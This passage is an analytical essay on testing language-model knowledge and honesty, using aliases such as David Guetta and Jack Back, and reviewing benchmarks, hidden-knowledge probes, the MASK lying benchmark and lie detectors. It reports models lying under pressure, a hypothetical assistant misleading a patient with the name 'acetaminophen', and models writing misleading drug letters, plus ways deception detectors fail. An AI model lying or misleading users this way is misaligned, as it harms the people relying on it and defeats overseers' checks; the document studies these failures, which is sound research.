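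In practice, though, a tester can often choose a rule without settling what beliefs are. Someone who asks a question once wants to know the chance of a right answer, which is the model's average accuracy over the wordings people are likely to use. If nine in ten people use the musicians' usual names, and both wordings are equally common, the first model's average rises from 40% to 48%. For a program that always sends the same question, testing the standard wording is enough.

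A developer who has to show that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, needs the any-wording rule, because a malicious user needs only one wording that works. One correct answer refutes the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but failures on forty wordings can't fully establish it, because another wording might succeed. A hospital whose doctors type brand names and generic names interchangeably needs the every-wording rule, at least for the names and phrasings its doctors use.

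### Definitions of knowledge, with and without closure

*Defining Knowledge* adapts five philosophical definitions to language models:

- a true belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs;
- a true belief with a justification, which for a model could be a sound chain of reasoning or a source in its training data;
- a basic state that we can't analyse into belief and something else, which for a model might mean that the fact is in some internal "knowledge bank";
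- a true belief that the model reached only by aiming at the truth;
- a belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

In principle, the usual sentence-completion test follows the any-wording rule, under which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes at least one wording of it. But a tester who tries only one wording is in practice applying the standard-wording rule, and will miss facts that the model could have supplied under another wording.

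The first definition is much stricter than this test. It requires what the paper calls belief⁺. A model believes⁺ p if it believes p, believes everything that follows logically from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false.

In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B correctly answers that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. By the usual test, it knows that platypuses are mammals. But it also answers that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore doesn't know that they are mammals by the first definition.

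This verdict seems too harsh. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is the kind of generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". A zoologist could say it while knowing that the platypus lays eggs. A better test would be the question "Do *any* mammals lay eggs?", since answering "no" would contradict the model's other answers. The fifth definition avoids the problem because it requires only that relevant consequences be probably right, and the paper concludes that Llama-3 does know the fact in this sense.

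Full closure would also require logical omniscience. A tester can check only some of a belief's consequences, so the result depends on which ones the tester picks. Llama-3 would have had a perfect score if it had been asked only the original question about platypuses and the one about fur.

Even so, the closure requirement does not cover aliases, because "Jack Back is a DJ" doesn't follow from "David Guetta is a DJ" by logic alone. The known-identity version of closure would apply only if the tester started from a longer belief, that Guetta is a DJ *and* that Jack Back is Guetta. Restatements do follow by logic alone, so under the requirement the model in the invented example knows at most two of the five facts under the musicians' usual names, those about A and B.

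A survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, found no agreed definition of knowledge. Of the computer scientists, 52% accepted knowledge as true belief, while 49% of the philosophers rejected it. The questionnaire didn't cover closure, so these answers don't show what either group thinks of the stricter version. The definition based on aiming at the truth had more support, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists, but it is the hardest to test. Asked in 2024 whether language models know anything at present, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

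### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as "encoded" if the model passes either of two tests that use the Wikipedia article's own text as a prompt, and as "known" if it passes all four of a separate set of questions, two direct and two reversed. To pass each test or question, the model must be right in more than half of its gradable responses out of eight attempts, so one lucky answer doesn't count.

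GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, but such models failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately and 11–12% even when they could think first. A tester who measured only encoding would conclude that these models know almost all of the facts.

The choice also changes the explanation of why models do worse on obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It immediately recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited, so most of its difficulty with obscure facts was in recalling them.

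Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. But they compared overall distributions of scores, which can hide changes on individual facts. Their questions also weren't designed to test aliases. If they had been, fewer facts would probably have counted as known under a rule that requires a correct answer for every wording.

### Knowledge that no answer shows

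A model might fail every question about a fact and still have it in its weights. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for such cases by checking how a model ranks possible answers, whichever one it would actually give. For a question q, they pair each right answer with each wrong one and define

K(q) = (pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

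The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal vectors for other questions. If the classifier gives a higher K than every output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to write "BMW", and its probabilities of writing each answer ranked only three pairs correctly. It ranked five correctly when it judged whether each answer was true. The classifier ranked all eight correctly,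 although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Across about 1,700 questions and three open models, the classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

Wrong answers alone, however many, therefore don't show that a model lacks a fact. A tester should at least ask the model to judge the right answer, and should examine its internal states if possible. The hidden knowledge is less useful to ordinary users. When the researchers let the classifier choose among a model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list, but a user would have to know the answer already to do that.

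Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as the average of K over all paraphrases of the question, but they tested only one wording of each question to save computation. Sampling a thousand answers to one wording does not show how the model would answer other wordings. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that appears hidden. If so, some of the 7.2% would count as known under an ordinary any-wording test, and rewording those questions would show how many.

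Later work offers a more mundane explanation for some gaps between what a classifier finds and the answers a model gives. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined models' verdicts and found that models mostly lose the information at the last step. If a model leans towards "true" for every claim, but leans further for true claims than for false ones, moving its cut-off point will correct many verdicts. A single correction of this kind raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

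A misplaced cut-off can't explain the whole result in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how answers to the same question rank against each other. Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A misplaced cut-off also doesn't explain why Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses".

The classifier may also be detecting something other than what this particular model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using either that model's internal states or another model's. On random samples of questions, the model's own states gave essentially no advantage. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, and none in mathematics. Predicting correctness differs from ranking answers, but the result is a reason to check any claim of hidden knowledge against a classifier trained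 on a second model's states.

### One wording per question

Current benchmarks mostly follow the standard-wording rule. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut these to 1,000 and corrected errors. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled another question, such as most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. This filtering makes the benchmark more varied, but it would also remove a second wording of the same question.

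The graders accept far more variation in the answer. Haas and colleagues tell the grading model to accept "Hyungwon Chung" for Hyung Won Chung, and to accept an answer that gives the full names of Barack Obama's daughters and then the familiar ones. A grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) lists accepted aliases and also allows abbreviations and equivalent names. So a model can get credit for answering with an alias, but these benchmarks don't check whether it can answer a question that contains one.

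Tests that reword questions may still keep the same names. The instructions for generating paraphrases in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require the key name in the answer to keep the same form. Rewording is easy to automate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) had a model write five paraphrases of each benchmark question, and the model refused for only 31 of 53,966 questions. Changing names takes more work because the tester needs a reliable list of aliases, like the Wikipedia redirects used in RedirectQA.

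Relying on a single wording matters more because of how benchmarks select questions. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark, FACTS Parametric, that also kept only questions that remained hard for models. If a model can answer a question in only half of its possible wordings, the filter is more likely to keep the question when it uses a wording the model fails on. Such a benchmark will therefore tend to understate a model's average accuracy across wordings, at least for the models used in the filtering and others like them.

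Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law and medicine, once each. They justify asking only once by showing that the total score hardly changed over ten repetitions, but repeating a question doesn't test other wordings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version with 3,000 questions, also asked once each. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. Since rewording usually moves averages by only a few points, the model's average over wordings may well be similar. The share of questions it answers correctly under at least one wording, or under every wording, could be much further from 68%.

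Some newer tests separate occasional success from reliable success. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeats easy questions many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one right answer was enough. When every answer had to be right, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored just over 92%. The exam applies the any-rule and the every-rule to repetitions, so different wordings could widen the gap. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact assesses whether chatbots give materially the same answer over time and "when asked in different ways", separately from whether the answer is accurate, though its first report covers only 22 questions.

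### Answering under one name and declining under another

Models can also decline to answer. Suppose two models both correctly identify David Guetta as a DJ. When asked about Jack Back, Guetta's alias, one declines to answer and the other answers that he is an actor. Both are right half the time, but the first is more useful because it doesn't mislead anyone.

A tester can penalize wrong answers by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues use λ = 1, apart from a category for partly correct answers. With λ = 1, a model that answers correctly under one name and declines under the other averages 0.5, while a model that guesses wrongly under the other name averages 0. With λ = 3, the guesser's average falls to −1.

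The penalty λ also determines when a model should decline. If its chance of being right is p, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets λ to 100, so the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. With λ = 1, a model that is 90% sure of its answer about Guetta but 10% sure of its answer about Jack Back should answer the first question and decline the second. It may be failing to connect the names even though it correctly judges how likely it is to be right.

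Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 got 50.9% of the questions right and 43.7% wrong, while Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong and declined the rest. With λ = 1, GPT-5 scores 7.2 and Claude 2.9, but with λ = 2, Claude ranks higher, with −13.4 to GPT-5's −36.5. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a prescription than for a pub quiz.

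For the every-wording rule, it helps to report both how often the model is right under every name and how often it is right under at least one name and wrong under none. The hospital might accept a model that says it doesn't recognise a brand name, because the doctor can then look it up or type the generic name. The hospital should worry much more about a model that confidently describes the wrong drug.

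Under the any-wording rule, a model's refusal to answer is not evidence that it lacks the fact. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer, and it may have known some of the answers. A tester who wants to show that a model lacks a fact should therefore ask again and insist on a best guess.

A single refusal reveals little about what a model knows. Haas and colleagues asked a model for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. The model replied that it couldn't find such a player and suggested that his name might be slightly different. The right answer was "Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo". The model may have known nothing about him, or it might have been able to describe his career if the question had used his full name. The benchmark has no second question to distinguish between these possibilities.

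Another drawback of scoring every refusal as 0, Jackson and colleagues point out, is that a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Artificial Analysis's overall index now counts accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct. Reporting both figures for each kind of name would show whether a model that is less accurate on aliases is guessing or declining to answer.

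Whether a model is right when it says it doesn't know something can depend on which rule is used. If a model knows that David Guetta is a DJ but doesn't recognise Jack Back as his alias, it may say "I don't know what Jack Back does for a living". That statement is true under the every-wording rule but false under the any-wording rule, because the model knows what the man does when he is called Guetta.

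## When a false answer counts as a lie

A model that says Jack Back is not a DJ has said something false, but it may not have lied. To tell whether it lied, a tester has to compare the statement with what the model believes, and needs a rule for when the two have the same content. The rule matters because the model may have a belief about "David Guetta" and make a statement about "Jack Back", which is one of his aliases.

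### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intent that someone believe S. Their test has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and takes three steps:

1. Pressure. The researchers give the model a prompt that makes a false statement tempting, for instance by casting it as a company's press officer, and record what it says.
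2. Belief. They ask the model about the same proposition three times, without pressure. If the answer is yes or no, they add two related questions to check that the belief is stable.
3. Comparison. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, if any, and a program compares S with B.

The statement S is a lie if it differs from the belief B, and honest if they match. The example counts as neither if the model avoids taking a position under pressure, or if its answers in the second step conflict. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of all examples in which the model did not lie. The researchers separately score accuracy, which is whether the belief is true.

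When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

### Scores, and what they leave out

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Some newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top scores in October 2026 were about 96%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) previews results for seven newer models. Most still fitted the old trend, but two were far more honest than expected for their computing power and were also among the most accurate.

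A model that scores 96% may state its belief much less often than that, because the score also includes responses that are evasive or come from models without a stable belief. According to Scale Labs, these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If that range holds for the top models, they openly stated their beliefs in only 61% to 71% of the examples.

The LessWrong post *Smarter models lie less* points out that unstable beliefs can also make a model look more honest. Suppose one model has a stable belief in all of 100 examples and lies in 30, while another has a stable belief in only 40 and lies in 20. The second has the better honesty score, 80% to 70%, although it lies in half of the cases where it has a stable belief. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in some analyses by leaving out the cases without a stable belief.

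The same rule can lead to three different verdicts on whether a model lied about Jack Back, an alias of David Guetta. Suppose a model under pressure denies that Jack Back is a DJ, and would also deny it without pressure, although it knows that David Guetta is a DJ.

- If every belief question uses "David Guetta", and the judge knows that the names are equivalent, the denial is a lie.
- If every belief question uses "Jack Back", the denial matches the model's belief and is honest.
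- If the questions use both names, the answers conflict, so the model has no stable belief and the denial isn't a lie.

This probably has little effect on the published scores, because the researchers generated the belief questions from the pressure prompts, so the names would usually match. It would matter a lot in a test that included aliases.

### One denial under three accounts of belief

On a coarse-grained account, "Jack Back is a DJ" and "David Guetta is a DJ" express the same proposition, so a model that believes the second and denies the first has denied something it believes. On a fine-grained account, the propositions differ, and a model that believes only the second makes a sincere mistake when it denies the first. On a fragmented account, whether the denial counts as a lie depends on whether the information about Guetta was available when the model answered the question about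 Jack Back.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A tester collects 100 false denials, each about a different person under a less common name. In every case, the model affirms the fact under the person's usual name. The tester then asks the model, without pressure, about the fact under the less common name and whether both names belong to the same person.

| What the tester finds | Cases | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Fragmented |
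|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model affirms the fact under the less common name too | 30 | lie | lie | lie |
| It denies the fact under that name and doesn't know the identity | 45 | lie | mistake | mistake |
| It denies the fact under that name and knows the identity, but shows no sign of having used it | 15 | lie | mistake | mistake |
| It denies the fact under that name, but its reasoning under pressure connected the two names | 10 | lie | mistake | lie |
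| Total lies | 100 | 100 | 30 | 40 |

The coarse-grained rule counts too many false answers as lies. When Lois Lane says that Clark Kent can't fly, she wants people to believe her, and on this account she believes that he can, because she believes that Superman can. But nobody would call her a liar. A defender of coarse-grained content can avoid this result by adding that liars must realise that their words contradict what they believe. Lois doesn't realise this, and neither do the models in the second row. But the tester then has to find out what the model understood by the name, which is most of what the fine-grained rule required.

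The fine-grained rule has trouble with the last row. A model that has just connected the names may well have concluded that Jack Back is a DJ, even if it denies this in a separate conversation. The tester should therefore look for the belief in the conversation where the model made the statement.

That can also change the verdict in the first row. Llama 3.2 3B often abandoned a correct answer under pressure, then gave it again in a new conversation. On the fragmented account, its false answer was a lie only if the correct answer was still available to it under pressure.

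Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example of a prompt that seems to change a model's belief. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they instead used prompts from MASK and then told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, even though it contradicted Gemini's answers in other conversations.

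There may not always be a fact about the exact content of a belief. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who has left a keycard at home. The belief that it is on the bed, the belief that it is in a coat pocket and the belief that it is on some flat surface may all predict the person's behaviour equally well. Aliases usually cause less trouble, because the two candidate beliefs predict different answers to a question about Jack Back.

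### Misleading with a true description

A speaker can also mislead listeners by choosing a name they won't recognise. Suppose a doctor has told a patient to avoid Tylenol, and the patient asks an assistant what is in a cold remedy. The assistant knows the patient has never heard of acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, and answers "acetaminophen" so that the patient will buy the remedy. The answer is true and the assistant believes it, so a test that compares statements with beliefs would classify the answer as honest.

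Coarse-grained content makes this case harder to describe. If "the remedy contains acetaminophen" and "the remedy contains the drug in Tylenol" have the same content, the assistant has told the patient what the patient needed to know. (Strictly, "the drug in Tylenol" is a description, but the patient may use "Tylenol" as a name for the drug.) With fine-grained content, we can explain the failure by saying that the patient learned the fact under a name that didn't help.

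But a fine-grained rule for lying may excuse the assistant's false statement. Suppose the patient asks whether the remedy contains the drug in Tylenol, and the assistant says no. When a tester later asks about the ingredients, the assistant answers "acetaminophen". That contradicts its denial only if it knows that acetaminophen is the drug in Tylenol, and an assistant that wanted to deceive would have a good reason to hide that knowledge.

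MASK was not designed to catch misleading truths. MASK's creators say in a discussion of the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* that they mark lies of omission as evasion, even though such lies manipulate what the user believes. The answer "acetaminophen" would probably not even count as evasion, because it directly answers the question.

### Whether intent settles the matter

Testing for intent to mislead seems to avoid both errors. Lois has no such intent when she says that Clark Kent can't fly, but the assistant does when it says "acetaminophen". The test classifies both cases correctly, whether or not the statement is true.

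However, it doesn't remove the problem of content, because intentions have contents too. The assistant intends the patient to believe that the remedy contains acetaminophen but not to believe that it contains the drug in Tylenol. If these are the same belief, the assistant intends the patient both to have it and not to have it. A tester therefore needs a fine-grained or fragmented description of what the listener believes, even if the model's own beliefs are coarse-grained.

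Intent is also hard to observe. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that is meant to change someone's beliefs from a habit that happens to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is more likely to have learned that whining gets the door opened than to be trying to fool anyone.

A similar experiment would work for names. The tester could tell the assistant that one customer is a pharmacist and another has never heard of acetaminophen, and give it the same reason to sell the remedy to both. If the assistant answers "acetaminophen" to both, it may just prefer generic names. If it uses the brand name with the pharmacist and the generic name only with the customer who won't recognise it, intent to deceive is a much better explanation. The tester would also have to swap the names,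 using customers who know only the generic name, to rule out a habit of speaking differently to professionals.

Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios in MASK to give the model an intent to deceive, but they don't check whether it has one. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described its own rigid posture and steady voice, the way a novel would. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it to guess who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a role, like an actor who says false things on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

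Ren and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier statements. Excluding evasive replies, its reports of having lied agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that the model could recognise the statements as false, but an actor could also recognise false lines after a play, so it doesn't establish that the model was lying.

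A model's actions would be better evidence of what it believes than its answers to further questions. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only talks can contradict itself without doing anything that shows which statement it believes. If a model can run code or spend money, a tester can check which statement its actions fit. Bets like those in Smolin and Wilder's experiments might also help, though a model that deceives carefully could bet as if its lie were true.

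### Letters about two names for one drug

A model can know that two names refer to the same drug and still write as if they referred to different ones. *When helpfulness backfires* used 50 pairs of names, each a brand name and a generic name for the same drug. For each pair, it asked five models for a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote all 50 letters, and Llama 3 8B wrote 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

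In earlier tests, these models had matched the brand and generic names almost perfectly, so ignorance of the identities doesn't explain this. Changing the instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and encouraged them to look for a logical flaw, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When the researchers also told them to recall how the two names were related, each model refused 47 and correctly explained that the drugs were the same.

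The results don't show whether the models were unwilling to refuse or failed to use what they knew. Permission to refuse could have removed a reluctance to disobey, but the advice to look for a flaw could also have prompted the models to retrieve the identity. Telling them to recall it improved the results further, which suggests that failure to retrieve it was part of the problem. On an account that treats knowledge as fragmented, a model that never retrieved the identity while writing was careless rather than dishonest.

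Training had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of good replies to such requests. It then refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs outside the training set, up from 12, and gave the correct reason in 79. It also refused more requests about writers and their pen names, which the training examples didn't cover. Some of this may be general caution, since it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

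It is less clear whether the original letters were lies than whether the models knew the identities. A brand-name product could have a problem that other versions of the same drug lack, such as a contaminated batch. The models were also told that there were new side effects, and a model might have believed it. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim new evidence. The models also wrote the letters for someone else to send, so it isn't obvious that they were asserting anything themselves.

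### Do models connect assertion with belief?

Someone who asserts a sentence normally presents themselves as believing it, while someone who reads it aloud does not. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, although it could easily be true. This is Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several open models, understand the connection between assertion and belief.

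The models judged whether it made sense for a speaker to say "*p*, but I don't believe that", for 200 statements *p*. Overall, they accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. They were no more likely to accept paraphrased versions, so their judgements didn't just depend on familiar wording.

In the next version, Robin read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and added the second half as a comment. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, while their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

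The models were worse at working out what a speaker must believe. Zheng and colleagues asked them what they would say if their evidence supported *p* but they believed the opposite. The models chose to deny *p*, which suggests that they follow a rule of asserting what they believe. But when given a speaker who said "*p*, but I don't believe that", they answered that the speaker could be in this same position, even though they would not have said it there themselves. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In the Qwen models and Claude Haiku, over 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't treat it as a requirement on speakers.

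This is a reason not to treat a model's judgment of whether someone lied as evidence about how its own statements relate to its beliefs. It doesn't show that models violate the requirement in their own statements, since their choices fitted it.

Sentences that use two names for the same person would make a useful further test. Lois can sensibly say "Superman can fly, but I don't believe that Clark Kent can". On a coarse-grained account, her sentence has the form "*p*, but I don't believe *p*", but it is absurd from her point of view only if she knows that they are the same man. A model that understands what assertion requires should accept the sentence from Lois before she learns this and reject it afterwards.

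### What a lie detector would have to detect

If a model's statements can't establish what it believes, a detector might find evidence elsewhere, such as in the model's internal states. But to test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled responses, some from MASK scenarios. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with more information about each case, it changed about 25% of them.

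Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a transcript. They scored these detectors by how often they ranked a lie above an honest response, where guessing gives 0.5. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data, but it was only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. In particular, detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role play. One explanation they offer is that a model may hold different beliefs while playing a role. The labels would then be wrong, and a detector could score well just by noticing the change of context. Similarly, if testers labelled every mistake about an alias as a lie, a detector could learn to flag unfamiliar names.

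Truth probes are classifiers that use a model's internal vectors, rather than its answers, to predict whether it treats a sentence as true. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe for lies can work on new cases only if different lies have something in common inside the model, which they may not. Similarly, a chess program may often use a tactic without having any internal feature that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search.

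A probe for beliefs faces a further difficulty with names. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief-like representation stay the same when a sentence is rephrased with the same meaning. If "Jack Back is a DJ" counts as a rephrasing of "David Guetta is a DJ", a probe would fail this requirement by correctly detecting that a model believes only one of them. A useful probe should instead give results that change with what the model knows:

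- If the model doesn't know that the names belong to the same man, and has learned about his work only under "David Guetta", the probe should mark only the sentence about Guetta as true.
- If the prompt then states the identity and the model uses it, the probe should mark both as true. If the result doesn't change, the probe may be responding to how familiar the name is.
- If the prompt says instead that Jack Back is someone else, the probe shouldn't mark the sentence about Jack Back as true just because it mentions Guetta.

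The probe should pass these tests with names that were not in its training data. It should also read the model's state as the model begins its answer, before the answer appears in the text. Otherwise a failure to recall a fact may look like a lie, because recognising a complete sentence as true is easier than producing the answer.

### What the impossibility result assumes

Another approach is to train models to report what they believe, even about matters that people can't check. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success. They count an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if

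Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every other answer ŷ

where o is what the model observes and the probabilities are the model's own. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess.

In one example, developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. The engineer labels all the training examples correctly but would miss subtle errors in harder code. A model that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's label would behave identically in training and differ only on the harder code. So if the training method favours neither, it may produce the model that predicts the engineer's label.

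The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a model could still be honest. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favour any of the models that perform optimally in training. The theorem would not apply to a method that could favour one of these models, perhaps by using the model's internal states.

Friedl and colleagues also make assumptions that exclude the problems with names. They assume that each variable has a unique name and that every question clearly refers to one variable in a language the model and its developers share. Jack Back's occupation and David Guetta's occupation are a single variable, so it could not have both names. They also assume that the model represents the same variables that exist in the world, so it can't treat Jack Back and Guetta as two people. Finally, they assume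 that models make the best possible use of what they know, which rules out fragmentation.

They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the model's picture of the world. Aliases raise a different problem, because the model may represent one person as two. If we extend their definition by treating each name as a separate variable, a model could honestly answer that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is an actor.
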